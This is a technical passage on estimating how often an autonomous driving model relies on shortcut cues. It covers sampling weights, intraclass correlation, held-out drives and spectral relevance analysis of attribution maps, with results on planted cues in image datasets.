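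The usual repair is to weight each drive by how common its conditions are in the target population. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, matched more than 8,000 hours of driving to a distribution taken from real-world data, with 70% on dry roads, 25% on wet roads and 5% on snow or ice. Suppose these shares also hold for the city model's future driving, and that the model sometimes steers by the tyre tracks of earlier traffic instead of the lane markings:

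| Road surface | Share of future driving | Test drives | Weight per drive | Frames in which the model follows tyre tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 70% | 360 | 0.78 | 1% |
| Wet | 25% | 38 | 2.63 | 6% |
| Snow or ice | 5% | 2 | 10 | 40% |

The weight is the share of future driving divided by the share of test drives. Weighting raises the estimated prevalence from 1.7% to 4.2%, which is closer to what the vehicle's users would experience. But two snowy drives contribute 2.0 of those 4.2 percentage points, so if both took place on the same afternoon, nearly half of the estimate depends on that afternoon.

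Unequal weights also reduce precision. A standard approximation divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. By this measure, the 400 drives give about as much precision as 235 equally weighted ones. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the use of tyre tracks varies no more between snowy drives than between dry ones.

If the data included no snowy drives, there would be none to weight. *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024) had a similar problem when it weighted recorded data to match a known reference distribution and found that some categories contained no observations. Weighting by a condition also requires a record of that condition, and *BATON*, for example, contains no weather data.

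Lu and colleagues compressed each scenario into 64 numbers and trained a classifier to tell one period's scenarios from another's, so they didn't have to choose the categories by hand. Where the classifier found a local difference, they weighted the scenarios by the ratio of the two periods' shares, up to a cap. This cut the errors for the second and third days to 0.63% and 0.97%.

However, the method needs scenarios from the target period, which a manufacturer does not have for future driving. It also stops when the two sets differ so much that a classifier can tell them apart with around 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier's accuracy was 53.4% for different weeks in the same region and 66.5% for different regions, so test drives from one city may be a poor basis for estimates about another.

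All these corrections assume that test drives within a category resemble future drives in that category. Wet drives on a familiar test route may not resemble wet drives in general, and collecting more drives on that route would not help. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists a sufficient sample size and test inputs that represent deployment as separate requirements.

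### How many independent frames the drives contain

Even a perfectly representative set of drives does not contain 720,000 independent observations. Frames from one drive share the weather, the route, the camera and often the same car ahead. Suppose each frame gets a 1 if the model relies on the shortcut and a 0 if it does not, with variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between two frames picked at random from the same drive, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation. The average over the *m* frames of a drive then has variance

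$$\frac{1}{m^2}\Big[m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\Big[1+(m-1)\rho\Big]$$

The first term in the left-hand bracket comes from the individual frames and the second from all the pairs of frames. With independent frames the variance would be σ²/*m*, so the correlation inflates it by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, called the design effect. Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent frames that would carry as much information.

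The city model has *m* = 1,800 frames per drive. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 1,799 × 0.2 = 360.8, and the 720,000 frames are equivalent to about 1,996 independent ones.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | With twice the frames per drive | With twice the drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90.95 | 7,916 | 7,958 | 15,833 |
| 0.2 | 360.8 | 1,996 | 1,998 | 3,991 |
| 0.5 | 900.5 | 800 | 800 | 1,599 |

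A single drive can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent frames, so doubling the frames per drive adds almost nothing. At ρ = 0.2 the limit is 5, which no number of frames reaches. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which deals with people's ratings of AI answers, gives a formula for the number of observations that one group needs to reach a chosen effective size. By this formula, a drive at ρ = 0.2 needs 16 frames to be worth 4 independent ones and 196 to be worth 4.9.

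*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports the same levelling-off in repeated ratings by language models. For the model with the most correlated ratings, increasing the number of ratings per item from ten to twenty raised the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123.

The engineers could therefore explain one frame per minute instead of one per second and keep most of the precision. At ρ = 0.2, the resulting 12,000 frames give the same precision as 1,765 independent frames. That is 88% of the effective sample size at one frame per second, for a sixtieth of the computation. Dense sampling is still useful for finding a single confirmed case, since sampling once a minute would usually miss a shortcut that is active for only two seconds.

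Some developers remove only near-duplicate frames. *BLUE* (2026), which trains driving models that also process language, compares the network's internal state in neighbouring frames and treats runs with a similarity of at least 0.99 as redundant. It keeps 10 frames from a run of 100 at a red light, and overall it removes about 15% of the training frames. Anyone who estimates prevalence by time from a sample thinned this way has to give each of those 10 frames a weight of 10, or the estimate will undercount time spent waiting at lights.

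### Estimating the correlation

The value 0.2 is only an illustration, and the engineers have to estimate ρ from their own data. The definition that *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) uses for a benchmark of maintenance questions suits this purpose:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

For drives, the first variance measures how much the share of shortcut frames differs from drive to drive, and the second measures how much frames differ within a drive. If the model relies on the car ahead in 4% of frames, the total variance is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. A standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points between drives gives a variance of 0.0077, about a fifth of the total, so ρ is 0.2. With 4.4 points ρ would be 0.05, and with 13.9 points it would be 0.5. With only a few frames per drive, the engineers would first have to subtract the variance between drives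 that chance alone produces.

Each quantity has its own ρ. A smear on the lens affects every frame of a drive or none, so its ρ is close to 1 and 400 drives give about 400 independent observations. *DiagnosticIQ* builds about 45 benchmark questions from each maintenance rule. Within a rule, ρ averages 0.896 across 30 language models, which gives a design effect of about 40. When *DiagnosticIQ* compares the closest pairs of top models rule by rule instead of question by question, it finds no statistically significant differences.

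*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a medical example in which 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 from each person, carry about as much information as 48 independent segments at ρ = 0.6. Because ρ is rarely known precisely, the guide recommends treating the number of people as the main measure of sample size. For the city model, the equivalent would be the number of drives, which is 400.

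The engineers can also get a margin of error without estimating ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which use the correlation present within each group. The engineers could instead resample whole drives. They would draw 400 drives at random from their 400, allowing repeats, keep all frames of each drawn drive, and recompute the prevalence. They would repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In the example, this would give a prevalence of 4% with an interval of roughly 3.1% to 4.9%. Treating every frame as independent would give 3.95% to 4.05%, which is about 19 times too narrow.

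Drives can be correlated as well. If the 400 drives cover only 20 routes, with 20 drives on each, and the averages of two drives on the same route have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect among the drives is 2.9 and they are equivalent to about 138 independent drives. Public datasets also contain a lot of repeated driving in the same places. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) divides the areas covered by nuScenes and Argoverse 2 into squares 60 metres wide. Argoverse 2 has nearly four times as many samples as nuScenes but only 1.7 times as many squares containing samples.

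### What each selection rule allows

The simplest rule is to pick drives at random from the target population and then frames at random within each drive. The share of shortcut frames in such a sample directly estimates their prevalence. However, the sample will include few drives in rare conditions. If 5% of driving takes place on snow or ice, only about 20 of 400 random drives will include those conditions.

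A stratified sample fixes the number of drives in each condition in advance. With about 133 drives each on dry, wet and snowy roads, the engineers learn far more about snow than they would from a random sample of the same size. To estimate the overall prevalence, they have to weight the three results by each condition's share of driving: 70%, 25% and 5%. If the shortcut varies equally between drives in all three conditions, the overall estimate is only as precise as one from about 240 random drives. Stratification is worth this loss of precision when the safety claim has to hold in each condition separately, because an average over all driving cannot show that it does.

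Event triggers make unusual behaviour easier to find, but a triggered sample alone is of little use for estimating prevalence. Suppose hard braking triggers a recording in 0.5% of driving time, and the model relies on the car ahead in 30% of the triggered frames. Those frames add 0.15 percentage points to the prevalence of this reliance across all driving. The other 99.5% of driving could add nothing or several points, and the engineers need a random sample of it to estimate how much.

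Triggers that react to bad outputs are particularly weak at finding shortcuts. In the city model's recordings, they could catch at most the 144 frames in which the car ahead misleads the model.

Explaining only failures has the same weakness, but it can show what share of failures a shortcut causes. If the model fails in 720 frames in total, and relying on the car ahead causes 144 of these failures, fixing this shortcut could remove a fifth of them. You can't tell from the failures alone how often the model relies on the shortcut without failing.

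The engineers would also need successes for comparison. If relevance on the car ahead appears in 60% of both the failures and the successes at traffic lights, it doesn't explain the failures.

A rule from 2016 selects frames for human readers. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it. To convey how the whole model behaves, its "submodular pick" chooses a few explanations that together cover as many important features as possible. Let *W*ᵢⱼ be the size of feature *j*'s contribution in explanation *i*. The importance of the feature and the coverage of a set *V* of explanations are

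$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}\qquad\qquad c(V)=\sum_j \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } i\in V \text{ has } W_{ij}>0\big]\;I_j$$

The algorithm starts with an empty set and keeps adding the explanation that raises coverage most, until it reaches the number a person is willing to read. The resulting set always has at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues showed people without machine-learning expertise six documents each, with explanations, and asked which of two text classifiers would work better in the real world. People chose correctly more often when the algorithm had picked the documents than when the selection was random.

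The same property makes the rule unsuitable for estimating prevalence, because once one selected explanation contains a feature, further explanations with that feature add no coverage for it. A cue that strongly influences the model's output in 4% of frames and one that does so in 40% might each appear in one of ten selected explanations. A very rare cue has low importance and may not appear at all. For camera images, the rule also needs features that are comparable from one image to the next, a problem that Ribeiro and colleagues left to future work.

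### Holding out whole drives

The sample should not include drives the model was trained on, because training adjusted the network to fit those frames. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) reports that DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end planner, scored 93.8 out of 100 on its training scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark and about 87.5 on scenes it had not trained on. The share of scenes that scored zero rose from 0.8% to 5.4%. Explanations from training drives could hide problems in the same way.

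Engineers also need separate drives for tuning the analysis, which involves choosing an attribution method, a number of groups and a threshold for calling a group suspicious. If they try several settings and keep one because it shows a clear group, or because it shows none, they cannot get an unbiased estimate from the same drives.

The split has to keep all frames from a drive on the same side. If the engineers assigned 80% of all frames at random to tuning, 96% of the remaining frames would have a neighbour one second away in the tuning set, so they would mostly repeat frames already used for tuning.

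Splitting the data by whole drives still leaves the splits overlapping in location, because different drives use the same streets. Lilja and colleagues found that 85.5% of nuScenes test samples and 41.9% of Argoverse 2 test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. Poh and colleagues report that 89.6% of NAVSIM test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene.

Poh and colleagues measured the effect by training each planner twice, once on NAVSIM's usual training set and once on a set that shared almost no locations with the test areas. They compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The three planners with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower after the geographically separate training, while a baseline without sensors scored 1.5 points lower. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where a drive in the usual training set had passed the same spot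 in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Training on another drive through a place helped almost as much as training on the test scene itself.

Whether to separate training and test data by place as well as by drive depends on the target population. A taxi service confined to a few mapped streets will keep returning to places from its training data, so a test sample should include them as often as the service will visit them. To support a claim about cities in general, the test sample should come from places that aren't in the training data. Naumann and colleagues achieved this by linking all driving sessions that passed through the same cell of a map grid and keeping linked sessions in the same set. If session A shared a cell with B, and B with C, all three went into the same set.

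Such groups can become very large, and moving whole areas changes the mix of conditions. In the geographic split by Poh and colleagues, Las Vegas's share of the test set rose from 33.5% to 55.6%. Anyone estimating prevalence from such a split would have to reweight it.

One could split the city model's 400 drives into 100 for tuning and 300 for the estimate. At ρ = 0.2, the 300 drives are worth about 1,497 independent frames, compared with 1,996 for all 400, and the margin of error on a prevalence of 4% grows from about 0.86 to 0.99 percentage points.

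## Grouping attribution maps with spectral relevance analysis

The engineers' 100 tuning drives produce 180,000 attribution maps, which would take 250 hours to view at five seconds each. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups the maps with a clustering algorithm, so a person only has to look at a few examples from each group. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in 2019, in the paper that exposed the horse classifier. Delzer and Bender wrote in 2026 that, apart from labelling images by hand, they knew of no broadly suitable alternative for finding which images share a shortcut.

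### From maps to groups

The analysis has seven steps:

1. Choose one output of the model and compute its attribution map for every frame.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size and normalise them, so that each becomes a list of equally many numbers.
3. Measure how similar each map is to its nearest neighbours, and ignore all other pairs.
4. Turn these similarities into a matrix, the graph Laplacian.
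5. Compute the eigenvectors of this matrix that have the smallest eigenvalues.
6. Sort the eigenvalues by size and look for a sudden jump, the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is the number of groups.
7. Use the eigenvectors to assign each map to a group, then inspect frames and maps from every group.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP maps, but *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* notes that any attribution method works. Lapuschkin's group shrank each map to 400 numbers by summing the relevance in each cell of a 20 × 20 grid. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave much the same results. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) averages within cells instead, and normalises each map by its own smallest and largest value. This normalisation removes differences in overall strength, but it also shifts the zero point, so the same number can mean evidence for the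 output in one map and against it in another.

A common measure of similarity is the Gaussian kernel. For two shrunken maps *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ it is

$$s_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Identical maps have a similarity of 1, and maps 2.4σ apart have a similarity of 0.05. The analyst chooses σ, which sets how different two maps can be and still count as alike. Comparing all pairs of 180,000 maps would take a table of 32 billion entries. Keeping only each map's 12 nearest neighbours leaves about two million links. Lapuschkin and colleagues set the number of neighbours to the logarithm of the number of maps. They gave every link a weight of 1 instead of a Gaussian weight, and found that weighting links by distance changed little.

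Let *S* be the matrix of similarities, and let *D* be the diagonal matrix that contains the sum of each row of *S*. The Laplacian is

$$L=I-D^{-1}S$$

Each row of *D*⁻¹*S* sums to 1, so we can read its entries as the probabilities of stepping from one map to each of the others in a random walk where steps to similar maps are more likely. If the maps form well-separated groups, the walk rarely leaves its current group, and this can be seen in the eigenvalues of *L*. An eigenvector of *L* is a list of numbers, one per map, that is only rescaled when multiplied by *L*, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor.

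Suppose there are only six maps. Four have their relevance on the car ahead and two on the traffic light. The similarity is 1 within each group, including that of a map with itself, and 0.05 between the groups. With so few maps the analyst can keep every link:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}
1&1&1&1&0.05&0.05\\
1&1&1&1&0.05&0.05\\
1&1&1&1&0.05&0.05\\
1&1&1&1&0.05&0.05\\
0.05&0.05&0.05&0.05&1&1\\
0.05&0.05&0.05&0.05&1&1
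\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row for the car adds up to 4.1, and each row for the light adds up to 2.2. At each step, a random walk therefore leaves the car group with probability 0.1/4.1, or 2.4%, and the light group with probability 0.2/2.2, or 9.1%. The eigenvalues of *L* are 0, 0.115, 1, 1, 1 and 1.

The first eigenvalue is always 0, and its eigenvector gives every map the same number. The second eigenvector gives each car map a 1 and each light map −3.73. Its eigenvalue is the sum of the two probabilities of leaving, 0.024 + 0.091 = 0.115. The remaining eigenvectors describe differences between maps of the same group, but maps within a group don't differ here. The largest jump between eigenvalues, from 0.115 to 1, comes after the second, which indicates two groups. The second eigenvector contains only two different numbers, so each map's number identifies its group. With real maps the numbers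 scatter, so analysts usually run a clustering algorithm such as k-means on them.

If the similarity between the groups were 0.5, the walk would leave one group with a probability of 20% and the other with a probability of 50%. The second eigenvalue would be 0.7, and the largest jump would come after the first eigenvalue, which suggests a single group. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate the same effect with points scattered around four centres that lie two units apart. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the four smallest eigenvalues are exactly 0, and with 0.4 there is still a clear gap after the fourth. With 0.8 there is no longer a gap, although the points are still scattered around four centres.

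For their own analysis they used a symmetric version of the Laplacian, *I* − *D*^(−1/2)*SD*^(−1/2), which has the same eigenvalues. They judged the gaps between eigenvalues by eye.

### Four ways to recognise a horse

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to PASCAL VOC 2007, the photo collection with the tagged horses, and analysed each of its 20 classes separately. For the older classifier's "horse" maps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and the fourth, and the maps fell into four groups. The relevance lay on a horse and rider in one group, and on wooden hurdles and other signs of a riding competition in another. The other two groups contained the source tag, one in portrait-format photographs and the other in landscape-format photographs. The cut-and-paste tests confirmed the tag's influence.

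The neural network's maps formed one group, and so did the photographs, which the algorithm arranged by colour and composition. The tag covers so few pixels that it hardly affects a comparison of whole photographs, but it dominates a comparison of maps in which it holds most of the relevance. Average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, was almost the same for the two models on "horse", at 80.5% for the older classifier and 81.6% for the network.

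The hurdle example shows what grouping by relevance adds to an analysis of success rates. Both models recognised horses more reliably in photographs with a hurdle, so someone who compared only success rates might conclude that both relied on it. According to the maps, only the older classifier did, while the network used the rider's knees and the horse, photographed from the front in mid-jump. Similarly, a driving model might brake more reliably at junctions with a car ahead without relying on that car, because such junctions may also be busier, slower or better lit.

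SpRAy also revealed a shortcut that people had missed when they checked maps from all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square images, so the researchers had filled the empty strips along the edges of each photograph by repeating its outermost pixels. For aeroplanes in the sky, this usually produced plain blue strips. The eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had unusually large gaps, and one small group of maps had its relevance on the padded top and bottom borders.

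The researchers then replaced the strips in other ways. In aeroplane photographs, random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score most and sky blue lowered it least. Mirroring the image or cropping it to a square also lowered the score. In photographs without aeroplanes, sky-blue strips raised the score. The effect was stronger in about 3,800 landscape photographs, where the strips were at the top and bottom, than in about 900 portrait photographs, where they were at the sides. The network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by the aeroplane, so the strips were only a contributing cue.

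Preparing medical images can also create shortcuts. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, trained networks on brain scans with and without the skull. Average accuracy was 71.1% with the skull and 81.6% without it. When they reduced the skull-free scans to black and white, which removed the contrast between grey and white matter, accuracy stayed between 78.1% and 81.6%. The relevance lay mostly along the brain's outline, which skull removal had sharpened. Driving software crops images and corrects lens distortion, which can also leave artificial borders.

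### Ranking a thousand classes by suspicion

An analyst can read 20 sets of eigenvalues by eye, but not thousands. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore replaced this step with a separability score. For each class, they take the numbers that the eigenvectors assign to the maps and divide the maps into groups several times, with a different number of groups each time. Fisher discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, then measures how far apart the groups lie compared with the spread inside them. If 𝕂 is the set of all these groupings and *R*(*C*) is the separability of grouping *C*, the score of the class is

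$$\tau=\frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C\in\mathbb{K}}R(C)$$

A high score for a class means that some of its maps differ sharply from the rest, which is a reason to look at that class first. Leaving out one group of maps at a time and measuring how far the score falls shows which group is responsible.

Anders and colleagues applied this to VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. To test the ranking, they checked by eye for likely shortcuts in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. A higher score was a strong sign of a shortcut among the top 20, but the score had almost no predictive value among the random classes and the bottom 20. A few of the lowest-scoring classes also contained likely shortcuts, so a low score is not evidence that a class is free of them.

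The suspicious groups were easy to describe on inspection. "Laptop" contained many near-copies of one computer-generated laptop lid, seen from the same angle on a white background. Images in one "mountain bike" group shared a grey border and a watermark, and those in one "garbage truck" group shared a watermark in a corner. "Carton" had two watermarks, one of which also appeared in many other classes. For "stole", a kind of shawl, the relevance lay on the heads of shop mannequins. In one "swimming trunks" group it lay on men's bare chests, but this group ranked only third out of 32 in contribution to the score. The two groups above it contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks that resembled each other.

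Their tests show why finding a group is not enough. They estimated the direction representing mannequin heads in the network's internal activations, and added it while the network processed images from 100 classes. With each image's scores scaled so that the largest had size 1, the average score of the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the average score of "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. But when they put the garbage-truck watermark on every test image, accuracy hardly changed, even though the watermark had high relevance and its group was clearly separate.

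A simpler outlier test on the network's activations, which needs no attribution maps, can miss shortcuts. Anders and colleagues tried one on small photographs to which they had added a grey patch. When they put the patch on images of other objects and relabelled these as aeroplanes, the test ranked every altered image above every unaltered one. It did barely better than chance when they instead put the patch on a quarter of the real aeroplanes, which makes the patch a shortcut. Those images still looked like aeroplanes in every other respect. Most frames in which a driving model uses a shortcut are equally ordinary, because the shortcut usually gives the right plan.

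### Which driving output to explain

Researchers have applied SpRAy to photographs, video games and brain scans. A search of preprints found no application to a driving or traffic-scene network, though such work may have appeared elsewhere. The closest work found, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026), clusters a driving model's internal features rather than attribution maps. Engineers applying SpRAy to a driving model therefore have to adapt it themselves, starting by choosing which output to explain.

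In the PASCAL analysis, every map in a run explained the same class score. Driving models have no classes, so the engineers have to pick a number that means the same thing in every frame. The steering angle that older models output is a problem on straight roads, where it is close to 0. The LRP contributions to steering left and right then nearly cancel, and normalising the map can magnify tiny differences. The engineers could analyse only clear left and right turns, in two separate runs, but this would leave out most driving. Planned speed has the same problem in the most important traffic-light frames, where the model plans to stop and the output is near 0.

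Models that score candidate trajectories offer other numbers to explain. The one that Gagvani and colleagues built gives each trajectory a cost and picks the trajectory with the lowest. Explaining the cost of the chosen trajectory is simple, but that trajectory may be a left turn in one frame and a stop in the next, so the maps would mostly group by manoeuvre. A better number for the city model at junctions would be the difference in cost between the best trajectory that stops and the best one that drives on. This difference has the same meaning in every frame, and the engineers can get its LRP map by subtracting one trajectory's map from the other's. They would need an extra map per frame and a rule for what counts as stopping. They would also have to leave out frames in which the model proposes no stop, although these may be the most worrying ones.

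Some planners, such as the one Motzkus and Bernhard examined, also give each trajectory four sub-scores, including one for traffic lights. Explaining a single sub-score makes suspicious groups of maps easier to recognise. Relevance on the car ahead is unremarkable if the output is planned speed, but it would stand out in a map of the traffic-light score, because that car is poor evidence that the light is green.

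A shortcut can act through any of the four sub-scores. Mapping all of them would increase the number of maps from 180,000 to 720,000 and produce four sets of groups to inspect. A sub-score may also have so little weight in the final choice that a shortcut in it never changes the plan.

### Objects that move across the image

SpRAy compares maps cell by cell. Suppose a map is normalised to add up to 1 and all its relevance lies on the car ahead, which fills one cell of the 20 × 20 grid. If the car is in the same cell in another frame, the distance between the two maps is 0. If it is one cell further left, the distance is √2. The distance to a map with all its relevance on a traffic light at the other end of the image is also √2, so the distance doesn't distinguish a car that has moved slightly from a different object.

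This problem had little effect on the 2019 analysis because the shortcuts stayed in place, with the tag in a corner and the padding at the border. Even so, the tag produced two groups, probably because it fell in different cells in portrait and landscape photographs. In a driving model, SpRAy should therefore be best at finding cues that are fixed relative to the camera, such as a smear on the lens, a reflection of the bonnet or the dashboard brake indicator in de Haan and colleagues' example. The engineers have several options for other road users and traffic lights.

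Using a coarser grid takes the least work. On a 5 × 5 grid, a car can move some way without leaving its cell, but a traffic light directly above it may share that cell. Blurring the maps also makes neighbouring positions more alike, and Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest similar smoothing as a preprocessing step. But blurring blends small, distant objects into their surroundings, and distant traffic lights are among the most important objects in the image.

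Brain researchers can solve the problem by aligning the maps. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) warps each attribution map to a standard brain before clustering, so that a given position corresponds to the same part of the brain in every patient. Streets have no equivalent template, but the engineers could project the relevance onto an overhead map of the road centred on the car. A vehicle 15 metres ahead would then always appear in the same place on the map, even if a bend or a hill shifted its position in the image. This requires a good distance estimate for every pixel. A projection that assumes flat ground would misplace traffic lights, which hang above the road, and the sky, the dashboard and dirt on the lens cannot be placed on such a map.

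Alternatively, software that labels each pixel could add up the relevance by type of object. Each map would shrink to perhaps ten numbers, such as the shares of relevance on the car ahead, the traffic light, lane markings and buildings. An object's position in the frame would no longer matter, and the groups would be fairly easy to name. This method is good for measuring a suspected shortcut but poor for finding an unexpected one, because it can only reveal cues that are on the list of object types. If the model steered by one particular advertisement, the relevance would be counted under "buildings" or "other", along with the relevance of many harmless features.

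The engineers could also cluster the relevance of units inside the network instead of the relevance of pixels. Units in deeper layers tend to respond to an object wherever it appears. Anders and colleagues compared several layers of VGG-16 and found that simple, fixed cues such as the laptop lid were easiest to separate at the input. The group with the bare chests, which vary in position and shape, came from an intermediate layer where the class "swimming trunks" separated best. No single layer suits every shortcut, so the engineers would have to analyze several. Groups from internal layers are harder to interpret, because a unit's relevance does not directly show what it responds to.

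### Several cameras and other inputs

If the city model has six cameras, joining their 20 × 20 maps end to end gives 2,400 numbers per frame. The engineers should normalise all six maps together. Normalising each camera separately would give a rear camera with 1% of the relevance as much weight as a front camera with 90%. Even with joint normalisation, the front camera will often account for most of the distance between frames, and a shortcut in a side camera may change the distances too little to form a group.

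Analysing each camera separately makes such a shortcut easier to find, but it takes six runs and hides strategies that combine cameras, such as checking the side and rear views before changing lanes. Projecting the relevance onto one map of the road combines all the views and puts an object that appears in two cameras' images in a single place, but it has the same disadvantages as it does for one camera. A quick first check is to compute only each camera's share of the relevance, which gives six numbers per frame. This would reveal problems such as a model braking because of what the rear camera shows, but not what in the rear image makes it brake.

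Pixel maps leave out a model's other inputs, which can matter a great deal. In the model by Gagvani and colleagues, the route command and the car's past motion enter separately from the single camera image. The researchers combined 9,000 images with three route commands and two driving histories and measured what made the model's internal features vary. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. These figures depend on the chosen combinations and do not measure relevance, but they suggest that a pixel map may cover only a modest part of what shapes the plan.

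The engineers can append the relevance of speed and route command to each list of numbers. If speed holds 60% of the relevance in some frames and 5% in others, that one entry will largely determine the groups. This helps to find a model that stays stopped because it is already stopped, but it may hide differences between the images. Running the analysis both with and without these entries is safer.

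### Groups that only reflect time

Consecutive frames look alike, and so do their maps. The tuning drives contain about 7,200 frames with a traffic light and a car ahead, from 600 encounters of 12 frames each. With the logarithmic rule, each map has about nine neighbours, all of which may come from the other eleven maps of the same encounter. The graph would then split into 600 unconnected pieces, with 600 eigenvalues of 0, and SpRAy's clusters would only show which frames came from the same encounter.

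*Self Supervised Clustering of Traffic Scenes using Graph Representations* (2022) groups traffic scenes rather than a model's explanations, and reports a similar result. Its clusters generally contained scenes that followed one another in time, though some had no recognisable pattern.

Attribution maps are less prone to this than raw images, judging by an experiment on the video game Breakout. Lapuschkin and colleagues recorded a neural network playing for about 95 seconds and clustered 931 time points. The raw images formed many small groups, mostly by time. The attribution maps formed two or three larger groups that matched phases of the game, such as early play against an intact wall and late play with the ball bouncing above it. These groups were informative because time and strategy changed together. In a drive, the light and weather also change with time, and a single recording isn't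 enough to separate these changes from a change of strategy.

To avoid groups of neighbouring frames, the engineers could keep one random frame per encounter. That leaves 600 maps and takes very little computation, but if a shortcut is active for only two of an encounter's twelve seconds, the chosen frame would show it only one time in six. Averaging the maps over each encounter uses every frame but dilutes such a brief shortcut. The engineers could also keep all 7,200 maps and link each one only to maps from other encounters. A shortcut that recurs at many junctions can then form a group, but one that appears at a single junction can't, because its maps are linked to unrelated ones.

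When a model takes in several past images at once, each image has its own attribution map. With four images, the engineers can keep all four maps, which gives 1,600 numbers per frame on the 20 × 20 grid, or add them into one map. The summed map is easier to cluster, but it no longer shows whether the model used the brake lights in the current image or those in an image from a second earlier.

Whichever option they choose, the engineers should report how many drives and encounters each group comes from, as well as how many frames it contains, because a group of 1,200 frames could come from 100 junctions across the city or from one 20-minute traffic jam.

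They also need a rule for assigning maps from the 300 drives reserved for the estimate to the groups found in the tuning drives, because spectral clustering assigns only the maps it was run on. They could give each new map the group of its nearest neighbours among the tuning maps. A strategy that first appears in the new drives would then be placed in an existing group unless they set aside maps that are far from all the tuning maps.

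## How reliably clustering recovers a known cause

SpRAy will give the engineers groups of frames no matter what the city model relies on. If no group looks suspicious, the model may have no shortcuts, or the clustering may have mixed the shortcut frames in with the rest. The groups don't show which. Researchers have therefore run clustering on networks whose shortcut or cause of failure they already knew, usually because they had planted it, and measured how much of it the clustering recovered.

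### Planted cues in five image datasets

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on five image datasets. Each has two classes and a cue that can serve as a shortcut:

- Squares: synthetic images of a small square that is dark or bright. The cue is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling: photographs of celebrities who smile or don't. The cue is the opacity of a watermark in the corner.
- CelebA Blond: photographs of celebrities with or without blond hair. The cue is gender.
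- Camelyon17: microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer metastases. The cue is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- Follicles: microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The cue is the follicle's size.

The first four datasets came in two versions of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had one value of the cue and 98% of the other class had the opposite value, so each class had ten images with the other class's usual value. In the asymmetric version, only one class had such a group of ten, and the other class was split evenly between the two values. Follicles was unchanged and had larger groups of exceptions.

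The networks learned to use the cues. On symmetric Squares, the network reached 97.5% accuracy on validation images with the same bias as the training images, but only 1.8% on balanced test images for the worst of the four combinations of class and cue.

SpRAy then had to divide each class by its cue. The table shows the results for the rare groups. The fourth column gives the share of each group found by SpRAy that belonged there, as reported by Delzer and Bender. The last column is derived from that share. In symmetric Smiling, for example, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the group that should have held the ten with a bold watermark. Of those 30, 20% had the bold watermark, so SpRAy found six of the ten.

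| Dataset version | True size of rare groups | Size of groups found | Share of found group that was correct | True cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 100% and 81.8% | 10 and 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 10 | 9 | 100% | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 20.0% and 58.3% | 6 and 7 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 10 | No usable groups | – | – |
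| Blond, symmetric | 10 and 10 | No usable groups | – | – |
| Blond, asymmetric | 10 | No usable groups | – | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 10 and 10 | None and 11 | – and 72.7% | – and 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 10 | 11 | 81.8% | 9 |
| Follicles | 125 and 114 | 92 and 145 | 76.1% and 63.4% | 70 and 92 |

The eight versions with groups of ten contain 120 such images, and SpRAy's usable groups recovered 58 of them. Three versions gave no usable groups, and a fourth gave them for only one class. The Follicles row is less certain than the others because its group sizes don't match the paper's description of that dataset.

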